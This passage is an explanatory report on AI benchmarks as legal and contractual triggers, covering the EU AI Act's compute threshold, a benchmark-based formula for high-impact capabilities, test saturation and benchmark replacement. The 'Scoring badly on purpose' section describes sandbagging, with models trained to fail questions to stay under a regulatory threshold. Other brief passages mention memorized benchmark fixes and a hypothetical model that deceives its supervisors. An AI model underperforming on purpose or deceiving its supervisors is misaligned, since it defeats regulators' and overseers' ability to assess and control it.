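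Testing also helps buyers compare costs. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input and $3.48 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $0.75 and $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini. A job with a million tokens of each would cost $5.22 with DeepSeek's model and $5.25 with OpenAI's. The real difference depends on how many tokens each model uses, so CAISI compared the cost of tasks that both models solved. DeepSeek's model ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark.

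### ARC Prize and the AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended more than 90 policies, on 23 July 2025. Six days later, the ARC Prize Foundation (2025) announced that all three recommendations from its March submission had "made it into the final plan". It had asked the government to build a diverse group of independent evaluation organisations, set up a federal hub for benchmarking, and make sure the United States led on global AI standards. The plan's instructions to NIST, quoted in NIST's slides, support parts of this claim.

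| ARC Prize's recommendation | Related tasks in the plan | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation organisations | Meetings at least twice a year on building evaluations; a consortium to develop measurement science; guidelines for agencies to run their own tests | Partial: these tasks support shared research and testing by agencies, but don't set up or fund independent testers |
| A federal benchmarking hub | Support for the science of evaluating AI; national security evaluations | Partial: NIST has a large role, but the plan shares the work among several agencies |
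| American leadership on standards | Use of the US position in standard-setting bodies | Close on the aim, but without ARC Prize's proposal to base it on open, scientifically validated benchmarks |

The foundation and the White House clearly agreed on a good deal, but that doesn't show that the foundation influenced the plan. The White House had received more than 10,000 public comments, and support for testing at NIST was not an unusual request. The government had also already started some of this work. In June, a month before the plan appeared, Lutnick had told CAISI to develop testing guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards.

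The foundation's account is also a little imprecise. It counts the plan's support for open-source AI as an adopted recommendation, although open source wasn't one of its three recommendations. It also quotes its March submission as proposing a benchmarking initiative at an agency "such as NIST/CAISI", but CAISI didn't get that name until June, so somebody must have updated the wording. The change is harmless in itself, but it means the quotation can't show how closely the original proposal resembled the plan.

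Credit from an official, or an early draft of the plan that changed after the submission arrived, would be stronger evidence of influence. A distinctive idea that appeared in both documents would also help, such as a call to measure how efficiently AI learns new skills. The tasks that NIST quotes include no such idea, and the only benchmark they mention is a voluntary test for tools that detect deepfakes.

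## Benchmark scores as triggers in laws and contracts

When CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2 from its tests in July 2026, it didn't have to give a reason, and gave none, because no company's legal position depended on the score. A legislature has less freedom when it writes a score into law. Suppose a city lets bus companies run an AI helpline only if the model scores 90% on the timetable test. The law has to name the test or say who will choose it, and the test has to stay the same long enough for developers to prepare. A developer that scores 89% will ask its lawyers whether an answer marked wrong, such as "quarter to two", should have been accepted.

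NIST avoids most of these problems by keeping its guidance voluntary. The best precedent for a binding score comes from American state laws on police use of face recognition.

### Virginia's 98% rule

NIST tests face recognition algorithms that developers send in, under a programme long known as the Face Recognition Vendor Test. In 2022 Virginia replaced a year-old ban on police use with a law that relied on this test. According to the Security Industry Association's *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022), it was the first state to require a NIST evaluation. The version for campus police, in the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty*, worked like this:

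1. The state's purchasing office decided which products the police could use.
2. It could approve a product only if NIST had evaluated it in the Vendor Test.
3. The algorithm needed "at least 98 percent true positives" on one or more NIST datasets relevant to its use. It also had to show "minimal performance variations" across race, skin tone, ethnicity and gender.
4. Vendors had to supply NIST results every year to confirm that they still complied.

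The law didn't specify which datasets were relevant or how small a variation had to be to count as minimal. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), a training document for police and prosecutors, describes the rule as 98% "across all demographic groups", which is stricter than what the legislature passed.

The purchasing office had to fill the gaps, so the Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) required 98% on at least five datasets in NIST's verification test or at least three in its identification test. Verification compares two photographs to see whether they show the same person, as a passport gate does. Identification searches a database for an unknown face, which is closer to what a detective needs. Because either test was enough, an algorithm could qualify for police work on its verification results alone.

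The rule also set no limit on false matches. The directive's list uses identification results that NIST labels "R=1, T=0", which means the right person must come first in the results and the algorithm returns a candidate however poor the resemblance. Suppose police run 1,000 searches for people who are in the database and another 1,000 for people who aren't. An algorithm that puts the right person first in 980 of the first group scores 98%, even though it returns a wrong face in every search of the second group. The law reduced this danger by barring police from using a match to establish probable cause for a warrant.

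The law was not updated as the test and the products changed. NIST renamed its programme the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, but the statute still referred to the Vendor Test. The Virginia State Police (2024) reported that their supplier's algorithms updated automatically during routine maintenance, so the version in use might not be the one NIST had tested. The 2025 directive dealt with this by instructing each police force to check with its vendor.

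It is hard to say whether the rule kept bad systems out, because hardly anyone used face recognition under it. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) found that no police department had reported any use in 2023 or 2024. The agency then surveyed local and campus forces. Of the 154 with usable answers, 151 said they hadn't used the technology, and 132 of those had never considered it. They mostly cited a lack of money or staff, or said they had never thought of it. Eight mentioned difficulty with the state's policy or reporting requirements, but the reasons listed did not include the accuracy threshold.

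The law expired on 1 July 2026. The campus police statute has gone back to its 2021 wording, which has no accuracy test and forbids face recognition unless another statute expressly allows it. Virginia's case shows that officials can turn a benchmark score into a list of approved products, but it provides almost no evidence about how well such a rule works when companies could lose a lot.

Other states tied their laws to the same test more loosely. The Colorado statute, as FindLaw published it in January 2025, requires an agency to test a face recognition service in operational conditions before using it for important decisions. The agency is exempt if the provider takes part in NIST's programme, whatever the provider's score, so a different kind of test can replace the operational one. The Policing Project, which drafts model rules for police, distinguishes tests of an algorithm from tests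 of a system as police use it, and recommends both.

A bill introduced in the Kentucky Legislature (2022) would have accepted a score of 99%, but the resulting law contains no figure. It requires a working group to write a model policy with a minimum accuracy standard that refers to NIST's test. Officials can then raise the figure without going back to the legislature, which is useful when algorithms improve every year.

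### Benchmarks and computing power in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act leaves even more to officials. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". As of April 2026, a model fell into that class under Article 51 if it had "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators were to judge this with suitable technical methods, "including indicators and benchmarks". A model also qualified if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decided that it had equivalent capabilities or impact.

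For that second route, the Commission must consider criteria that include the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model), the amount and quality of training data, the computing power used for training, and whether the model handles text, images or other material, according to Prighter's *Annex XIII*. It must also consider benchmark results and the size of the model's market.

A company has good reason to care how its model is classified. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Yet Article 51 does not specify a benchmark or a passing score.

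The only number in the article concerns computing power. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as one multiplication. For most language models, a good estimate of the total is:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling the amount of text raises the total to about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold, so the model is presumed to pose a systemic risk.

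The measure lawmakers settled on, the number of training operations, has practical advantages over a benchmark score. A developer can work out the number before training starts, and so knows in advance which duties will apply. A benchmark score is available only when there is a model to test, and it depends on the harness. Counting operations also doesn't require anyone to write questions, keep them secret or decide whether an answer is right. The count doesn't saturate either, since a developer can always use more operations.

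But the number of operations measures the computation used to train a model, not the capabilities and risks the law is meant to address. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage of the Act, says that thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risk. Two trends have made the number of operations a weaker predictor since 2023. Developers use far more computing power, so a fixed threshold covers models that are no longer among the most advanced, which is a reason to raise it. They have also learned to get more out of each operation, so a model below the threshold can be as capable as an older one above it, which is a reason to lower it.

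The Commission can change the figure through a delegated act, without reopening the whole law. In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months, according to the same report. In November, the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* listed evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control as the first topics for its independent advisers. It didn't mention the threshold, so a change does not look imminent.

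Outsiders also have trouble checking the figure. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify both computing use and evaluation results.

### A formula for high-impact capabilities

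*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the most detailed plan for using the benchmark clause. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren wrote it as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

Their first step is to choose the benchmarks. Each should measure general abilities or a skill that the others miss. It should also be widely accepted, as shown by signs such as more than 100 citations or regular use in companies' own comparisons, so de facto standards would have the best chance of becoming formal ones. The questions should be public, and a run should cost no more than about $1,000. ARC-AGI-3's official test meets neither condition, because its games are hidden and one run of a leading model costs tens of thousands of dollars.

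The requirement for public questions can bring legal fairness into conflict with accurate measurement. A company that faces new duties because of a test can fairly ask to see the questions, run the test itself and dispute the result. But it could then train its models on those questions. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that the regulator could keep extra hidden questions to check for this.

Their suggested set has six benchmarks, and they worked through an example with four: MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GPQA Diamond, the hardest level of a mathematics test called MATH, and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They ran these on 33 models and combined the scores using principal component analysis, a method for summarising many related measurements in fewer numbers:

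1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. In each column, subtract the average score, *m*, and divide by the spread of the scores, *s*. An easy test and a hard one are then on the same scale.
3. Find the weighted sum of the columns that differs most from model to model. This is the first principal component, and its weights are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on.
4. To rate a new model with scores *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, add up *p* × (*x* − *m*)/*s* for all the benchmarks.

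With scores written as fractions, the result simplifies to:

Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The regulator then picks a reference model, and any model that scores at least as high counts as having high-impact capabilities. In the example, the reference is OpenAI's GPT-4o and the threshold is 0.99. Here are two invented models:

| Benchmark | Weight | Model A | Weighted | Model B | Weighted |
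|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 78% | 2.03 | 70% | 1.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 3.27 | 52% | 1.70 | 41% | 1.34 |
| MATH | 2.30 | 60% | 1.38 | 50% | 1.15 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 90% | 1.78 | 85% | 1.68 |
| Total minus 5.25 | | | 1.64 | | 0.74 |

Model A is over the threshold and model B is under it. But a regulator would have to publish the weights with more decimal places, because with the rounded weights GPT-4o scores 0.98 and falls below the threshold it is supposed to define.

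The statistics may not be necessary. After standardisation, the four benchmarks have almost equal weights, and Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a plain average as a simpler alternative. In their table, the same nine models are at or above GPT-4o's level by either method. A strong argument for the average is that a judge could understand it without a statistician's help.

The table also shows that a rule based on benchmarks would regulate different models from one based on computing power. Meta reported training Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the Act's threshold, but the model scores only 0.52. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scores 1.11, although its training took roughly 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations, estimated from its size and 18 trillion training tokens, which is below the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues call their data a proof of concept with many known failures, so these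 scores illustrate how the two rules can differ but don't settle which model was more capable.

They also found that the ranking of the models changed little when they added random noise to the scores or removed a benchmark. Small errors matter more for a legal threshold, because they can change whether a model falls above or below it. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o. It would have crossed the threshold with a GPQA Diamond score 1.6 points higher, which is three or four more correct answers out of 198.

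### What saturation does to the threshold

The maximum score on the scale is 4.90, for a perfect result on all four benchmarks, and models have moved quickly towards it. GPT-4o scored 44% on GPQA Diamond, while by April 2026 CAISI had recorded 87% for the small GPT-5.4 mini. If the regulator kept GPT-4o as the reference, the rule would soon cover ordinary models as well as the most advanced ones.

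Raising the threshold works only while there is room above it. A model that scores 97% on every test gets 4.60 and one that scores 95% gets 4.39. The regulator would have to set the threshold within that narrow gap, where a few faulty questions could determine which companies exceeded it.

Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore propose reviewing the benchmarks, thresholds and test instructions every six months. They would retire a benchmark once the three best models scored within one percentage point of the maximum. That is a demanding definition of saturation. If 4% of a test's official answers were wrong, the best models might stay near 96% and the test would never be retired. To allow for such errors, the proposal would let the regulator lower the maximum.

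Frequent revision keeps the test useful but gives companies less notice. A developer that starts training in January may finish in August under different benchmarks and a higher threshold. It would know from the start how much computing the training would use, but could only guess whether the benchmark rule would cover the finished model.

A rising threshold also releases older models from the extra duties, although they are just as capable as before. This follows from the Act's definition, which compares each model with the most advanced ones. Releasing older models makes less sense if the aim is to prevent harm, since a model that can help someone attack a hospital's computers doesn't become safer when other models improve. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, propose combining a capability test with tests for specific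 dangers, such as cyberattacks, though they acknowledge that safety benchmarks are still in development. Only models that crossed the capability threshold, or were meant for high-risk uses, would need the more expensive safety tests.

### Scoring badly on purpose

Under this rule, a company might prefer a low score, even though it wants the highest score it can get for a release announcement. It could lower the score deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging, by training the model to fail certain questions or running the test with settings that don't suit it.

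An early exit in the proposal would make it easier to get below the threshold. To save the cost of running every test on weaker models, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest starting with MMLU-Pro and stopping if a model scores below 65%. Under the full formula, the invented model A would have to drop from 78% to 53% on MMLU-Pro to get below the threshold. With the early exit, a drop to 64% is enough, because testing would stop before anyone calculated the full score, which would still be above the threshold at 1.28. Hobbhahn and colleagues say the percentages are only illustrative, but any early exit creates a similar opportunity.

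They suggest several defences. The regulator would specify the prompts and the number of runs, and ban training on the test questions to raise or lower the score. Statistical checks and whistleblowers might expose cheating. If the regulator got a much better result using the company's stated method, the regulator's result would count.

They also expect companies to worry about their reputations, since customers would take a low score as a sign of a poor model. Reputational pressure works best for tests that customers still notice. Baack and colleagues found that MMLU had dropped to 35th place in announcements of closed models, so a low score on a test of that generation might not hurt a company's reputation. A company could also advertise a high score obtained with its own harness and report a low one to the regulator, though the regulator could then compare the two.

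A model can score low without anyone intending it. In the example table, DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models of early 2025, came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before answering. Safety filters can also lower scores. When Claude Fable 5 refused science questions, its GPQA Diamond score dropped from 93% to 56%, which would take about 1.2 off its total in the formula. A regulator that saw only the scores couldn't distinguish these cases from sandbagging. It would need transcripts, and preferably the ability to run the model itself.

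### Panels and lists of traits

A law can also leave the decision to people, as the AI Act does in its second route. The scientific panel can send the Commission a formal alert about a model, and the Commission then weighs the criteria in Annex XIII. Because no single score decides the outcome, a developer can't avoid designation by failing one test, but the outcome is also impossible to calculate in advance.

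OpenAI and Microsoft chose a similar solution for AGI. Under terms they announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. The companies named no benchmark in the announcement. OpenAI had money at stake and could have trained a model for any test in the contract, so a fixed score would have given Microsoft little protection. Experts can consider evidence that nobody foresaw when the companies signed. But they still need a definition of AGI, and a panel that used OpenAI's could reach a different verdict from one that used Chollet's. The companies can also agree to change the contract, so the October 2025 terms may not be the ones that finally apply.

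The proposed US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act relies on a list of "precursor" traits. Such a list can't saturate and can cover abilities for which no good benchmark exists. But someone still has to decide whether a model has a trait. Suppose a law banned any model that can deceive the people who supervise it, and a model did so in 3 of 1,000 trials. Officials would have to decide which trials count and how many deceptions are too many, and the developer could challenge both decisions in court.

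## Replacing a saturated test without losing the scale

A law or contract that names a score works only while the test stays the same. Comparing this year's models with those of three years ago also requires an unchanged test. But a fixed test soon becomes too easy to rank the best models, so its maintainer has to choose between keeping scores comparable over time and continuing to distinguish those models.

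Maintainers and testers have tried three ways of replacing saturated tests, and users lose something with each. They have released harder tests under familiar names, retired tests openly, and combined several tests in an index, replacing each test as it becomes saturated.

### A harder test with a familiar name

GLUE, a set of nine language tasks released in 2018, is the classic example of a saturated test that was replaced. Leading systems passed its human baseline within about a year, and a team that included several of its creators released SuperGLUE. They kept the two hardest tasks, added harder ones and again averaged the results into a single score. Researchers could easily interpret the new score because it worked like the old one, and those who had followed GLUE moved to SuperGLUE. In less than two years, systems had passed SuperGLUE's human baseline as well.

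MMLU-Pro did the same for MMLU in 2024. It removed trivial and faulty questions, added ones that need more reasoning, and raised the number of answer options from four to ten. The extra options alone make scores on the two tests incomparable. On identical questions, a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 70% with four options (60 + 40/4) but only 64% with ten (60 + 40/10). A reader who notices only the similar names might think the model had got worse.

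The original abstract of *Humanity's Last Exam* described 3,000 questions and called the exam "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". By January 2026, when *Nature* published *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the exam had 2,500 questions and its makers had replaced "final" with "expert-level". They have since released HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, they cleaned and refined the original questions with help from research communities, then chose 500 that test reasoning and 500 that test knowledge.

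*Humanity's Last Exam* wasn't saturated. In August 2026, the best score Artificial Analysis listed for it was 55.5%, by Claude Fable 5 with a weaker model as its fallback. The exam's disputed answers were a better reason for a new version, so HLE-Diamond is mainly a repair, unlike SuperGLUE, which was a harder test than GLUE.

Repairing a test also breaks its scale. Artificial Analysis warns readers not to compare its scores on Humanity's Last Exam and HLE-Diamond directly. It had run the old exam on 2,158 text-only questions, but 272 of HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions include images. It grades every model on all 1,000, so a model that can't process images will score at most 72.8% unless it guesses some of those answers from the text. Outsiders had already produced their own corrected versions of the old exam, so "a score on Humanity's Last Exam" can now refer to several different tests.

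### The retirement of FrontierMath Tier 4

Epoch AI retired Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, more openly. Mathematicians wrote most of its problems by doing a few weeks of research in their own field and condensing the result into a question whose answer a program can check. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that when Tier 4 came out in July 2025, AI had solved only 3 of its 50 problems in all the runs so far, and Epoch AI's website suggested that AI might not solve some of them for decades. Fourteen months later, Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

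| Version | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | Best model at launch, July 2025 | about 5% |
| v1 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| v2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% |
| v2 | Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% |
| v2 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |

The last figure is OpenAI's own. The company's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds it to 98% and says that the model "saturates" the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that the current version has 43 problems, two of them public. A model that solved 40 of the 41 private problems would score 97.6%. Each problem is then worth 2.4 points, so a difference of one problem would account for the gap between the 90.2% in the table and the 88% that Fable 5 scored in Epoch AI's own run.

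Epoch AI based its verdict on whether any model had ever solved each problem, not on that score, and Astra had just solved the only one left. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

Relying on this criterion alone could mean retiring a test too early. If a model had a 10% chance of solving each of 41 problems in any one run, 60 runs would have a 93% chance of solving every problem at least once, but the model's average score would still be 10%. Astra's score rules out that explanation here, though Tier 4 can still distinguish between weaker models.

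The rise from 5% to 97.6% also spans two versions of the test. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June, Epoch AI released a corrected version, with 135 problems fixed and another 12 removed across all four tiers, together 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4, it fixed 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. If all 19 had been impossible to get right, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the first version of Tier 4. Some of the jump after GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% therefore probably came from the corrections, but measuring how much would require running the same model on both versions.

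Training on leaked answers is a less likely explanation. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the first version. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see. If the model had relied on leaked answers, it would have done better on the problems OpenAI could see.

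Epoch AI keeps the first version of the test online as *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, with a log of corrections. In January 2026, for example, it found faults in two problems. One had a faulty grading program, so Epoch AI regraded the saved answers. The other had an error in the question, so Epoch AI gave the corrected question to every model that had scored above 10%. Readers can see which old scores changed and why, which is more than most successor tests offer, but the series of scores still ends.

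The replacement test starts a new scale, with scores near zero. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a test of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a program that checks proofs, on a budget of $300 per problem. The test doesn't need an answer key, which could contain errors, although someone could still mistranslate a conjecture into Lean. Astra solved 2 of the 68, or 3%, and the other four systems solved none. Astra scored 97.6% on another FrontierMath test, but neither score helps a reader interpret the other.

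### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

A test's maintainer can retire it, but a large user can also abandon it. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the test, and it recommended that other developers do the same. OpenAI had helped create SWE-bench Verified, so it was partly criticizing its own work.

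The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. It picked 138 of the 500 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One task required a function called `get_annotation`, although the bug report never mentioned that name.
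- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the report hadn't asked for. One original fix had dealt with three separate bugs, but the task described only one of them.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI reviewed, all of which o3 often failed. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%, so the record of 80.9% was already close to the practical limit.

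A model can pass a faulty task if it has memorized the original fix, and OpenAI found signs of this too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the bug report didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning included details from the software's release notes. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to check what they had memorized. All three reproduced parts of some original fixes or task descriptions, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when given little more than a task's identification number.

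OpenAI gives examples of memorisation but doesn't estimate how many points it adds to a score. It also had a commercial reason to stop using the benchmark, since a rival's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, held the record. But others can check its main evidence, the faulty tests, and its conclusion follows from simple arithmetic. Once a model scores near 84%, it can gain much more only by guessing or remembering what the faulty tests require.

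OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, while admitting that it too has some contamination. The recommendation wasn't binding, and the American government's testing centre was still using SWE-bench Verified in July, five months later. Epoch AI also kept running it, on 484 of the 500 tasks, but says it significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, so even people who stay with an old test may not be using the same scale as before.

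### An index with changing parts

A composite index seems to solve this problem, because it can keep its name and 0-to-100 scale while the tests inside it change. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, now at version 5.0.1, is a weighted average of nine tests. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter of the index. HLE-Diamond counts for 10%, so a model that gains 10 points on it gains 1 point on the index. The EU proposal for identifying high-impact models would also use a weighted average, with its own set of tests.

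Artificial Analysis (2026) announced changes to the parts in June, August and September. A later post covers version 4.3.

| Update | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 4.1, June | Upgraded three tests, removed one and gave more weight to agent tasks |
| August | Improved the grading, which raised scores slightly |
| 4.2, September | Added two tests of office work and removed GPQA Diamond as saturated |
| 4.3 | Upgraded a coding test and replaced a banking test that had joined in June |
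| 5.0, October | Removed another test of office work |

Replacing a saturated test can change a model's index score even when the model hasn't changed. If the old test counts for 10% of the index and a model scores 95% on it, replacing it with a test on which the model scores 50% lowers the model's index score by 4.5 points. To keep the comparison fair, the maintainer has to run every older model on the new test, which costs money and becomes impossible when a company withdraws a model. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, keeps scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 in separate fields and marks models that have no new score as not available.

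Some parts of the index are also hard to interpret on their own. In the most heavily weighted test of office work, AI judges compare models' reports in pairs to produce a chess-style Elo rating. The index converts this rating to a fraction with the formula (Elo − 500)/2,000. GPT-5.5 at medium effort has a fixed rating of 1,000, which gives 0.25. The test counts for 15 points, so it adds 3.75 to that model's index. Artificial Analysis says it may change the numbers in the formula as models improve.

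For a physics test, the firm dropped the 30 of 70 problems that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. A model that solves those 30 and half of the rest would score 71% on the full test but 50% on the remaining 40. Removing the easy problems makes better use of the scale, since they no longer separated the top models, but physics scores from before and after the change measure different things.

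The firm publishes its weights, prompts and grading rules, so readers can see how it calculates the index. They can't fully reproduce it, because at least two of the nine tests, worth 20% of the total, use private tasks. That loss seems worth accepting, because private tasks are harder to train for. The choice of tests is harder to justify to someone who would have chosen differently. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it scored five points below Claude Fable 5.1 on this index but two points above it on Epoch AI's.

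### Linking scores across tests

Epoch AI's index works differently. When statistical offices update the basket of goods behind a consumer price index, they price the old and new baskets for the same period and use the overlap to join the two series. Models that have taken both an old and a new test can provide the same kind of overlap. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each model an ability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*:

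expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that gives a score of 50% where ability equals difficulty. The American government's testing centre used the same kind of curve to rank DeepSeek V4 Pro, but applied it to single tasks, whereas Ho and colleagues apply it to a benchmark's average score. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability, and is low for a test that mixes easy and hard questions.

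With a slope of 1, a model of ability 2 scores 88% on a test of difficulty 0 and 50% on a test of difficulty 2. In an invented example, two models have taken both tests, and a third came out after testers had stopped using the old one.

| Model | Old test (difficulty 0, slope 1) | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 27% |
| B | 88% | 50% |
| C | not run | 88% |

1. The old scores put A's ability at 1 and B's at 2.
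2. B scores 50% on the new test, so the new test's difficulty must equal B's ability, which is 2.
3. A is one unit below that difficulty. With a slope of 1 it should score 27%, and it does. With a slope of 2 it would have scored 12%.
4. C scores 88% on the new test, so it must be two units above the difficulty. Its ability is 4.

C now has a place on the old scale without having taken the old test. It would have scored about 98% on that test, and a model of ability 5 would have scored 99%, so the test could hardly have distinguished between them. On the new test, they would score 88% and 95%.

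Real scores never fit this neatly, so a computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that come closest to all the scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because those models do little to connect the tests.

The data also can't determine where the scale starts or how long a unit is. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4's ability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. Epoch AI converts these to larger numbers for its public index.

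The result is a series longer than any single test could provide. It shows the best models gaining about 0.55 units a year, with the rate nearly doubling around April 2024. The second finding needs some caution because when Ho and colleagues tried their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average.

### Where a single scale misleads

The link is weak when a new test is very hard. On FrontierMath Erdős, four of the five systems scored zero. The formula approaches zero without reaching it, so any sufficiently high difficulty would fit those four scores about equally well. Similarly, Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models have done well on them yet.

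Faulty questions cause the opposite problem at the top of the score range. If 16% of a test's tasks are impossible, the best possible score is 84%. At a slope of 1, the formula converts that score to an ability only 1.7 units above the test's difficulty, however good the model is. Harnesses also matter, because many scores come from outside testers who ran their models under different settings. The method counts each benchmark as a single result, so splitting one test into two similar halves would double its influence without adding information.

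Users give up simplicity too. Anyone can understand "40 problems out of 41", but an ability of 2.65 means little without other models to compare it with. The code is public, so an expert can check the calculation. But the estimates all depend on one another, so when a maintainer corrects one benchmark, the estimated ability of a model never tested on it can change.

The most serious problem is the assumption that one number describes a model's ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false but defend it as a useful simplification. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explains on average about 81% of the variation between models. But Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

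Specialised models can distort the link between two tests. Suppose the only models to take both an old general test and a new coding test are coding specialists, each one unit better at coding than at everything else. They will score higher on the new test than their general ability predicts, so the new test's estimated difficulty will be one unit too low. An all-round model that takes only the new test will then get an ability estimate that is one unit too low. Testers can reduce this error by choosing models from several companies to take both tests, but coding and reading images will still be different skills whichever models they choose.

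The same problem affects people who use the index to choose a model. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering tests alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164, while Astra's 170 in mathematics is a record. A software company that went by the overall index would choose Astra, although Fable 5.1 does better on the tests closest to the company's work. Epoch AI also publishes the separate scores, which are more useful to such a company than the overall index.

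## Whether a widely used benchmark measures AGI

A software company can check an index against its own work, but claims about AGI are hard to check this way because people disagree about what an AGI would have to do. Such claims therefore depend heavily on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability people use it to measure. A test's popularity is weak evidence of construct validity, since a company may report a test only because its rivals do.

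Psychologists look for two patterns in test scores, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies both to AI. Tests of the same ability should broadly agree, so a model that does well on one mathematics test should do well on others (convergent validity). Tests of different abilities should agree less (discriminant validity). If the invented bus timetable test ranks 30 models almost exactly as another timetable test does, that is encouraging. But if a spelling test also ranks them that way, the timetable test's scores may only reflect which models are newer and larger. AI tests often have this problem. In the data behind Epoch AI's index, a single ability number per model explained most of the variation in scores.

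### GPQA Diamond's change of use

GPQA Diamond was designed for research on scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise an AI that knows more than they do. This research needs questions that experts can answer but other people can't settle by searching the internet. To test a method of supervision, a researcher can give such a question to a non-expert, let an AI argue for an answer, and see whether the non-expert ends up believing the right one.

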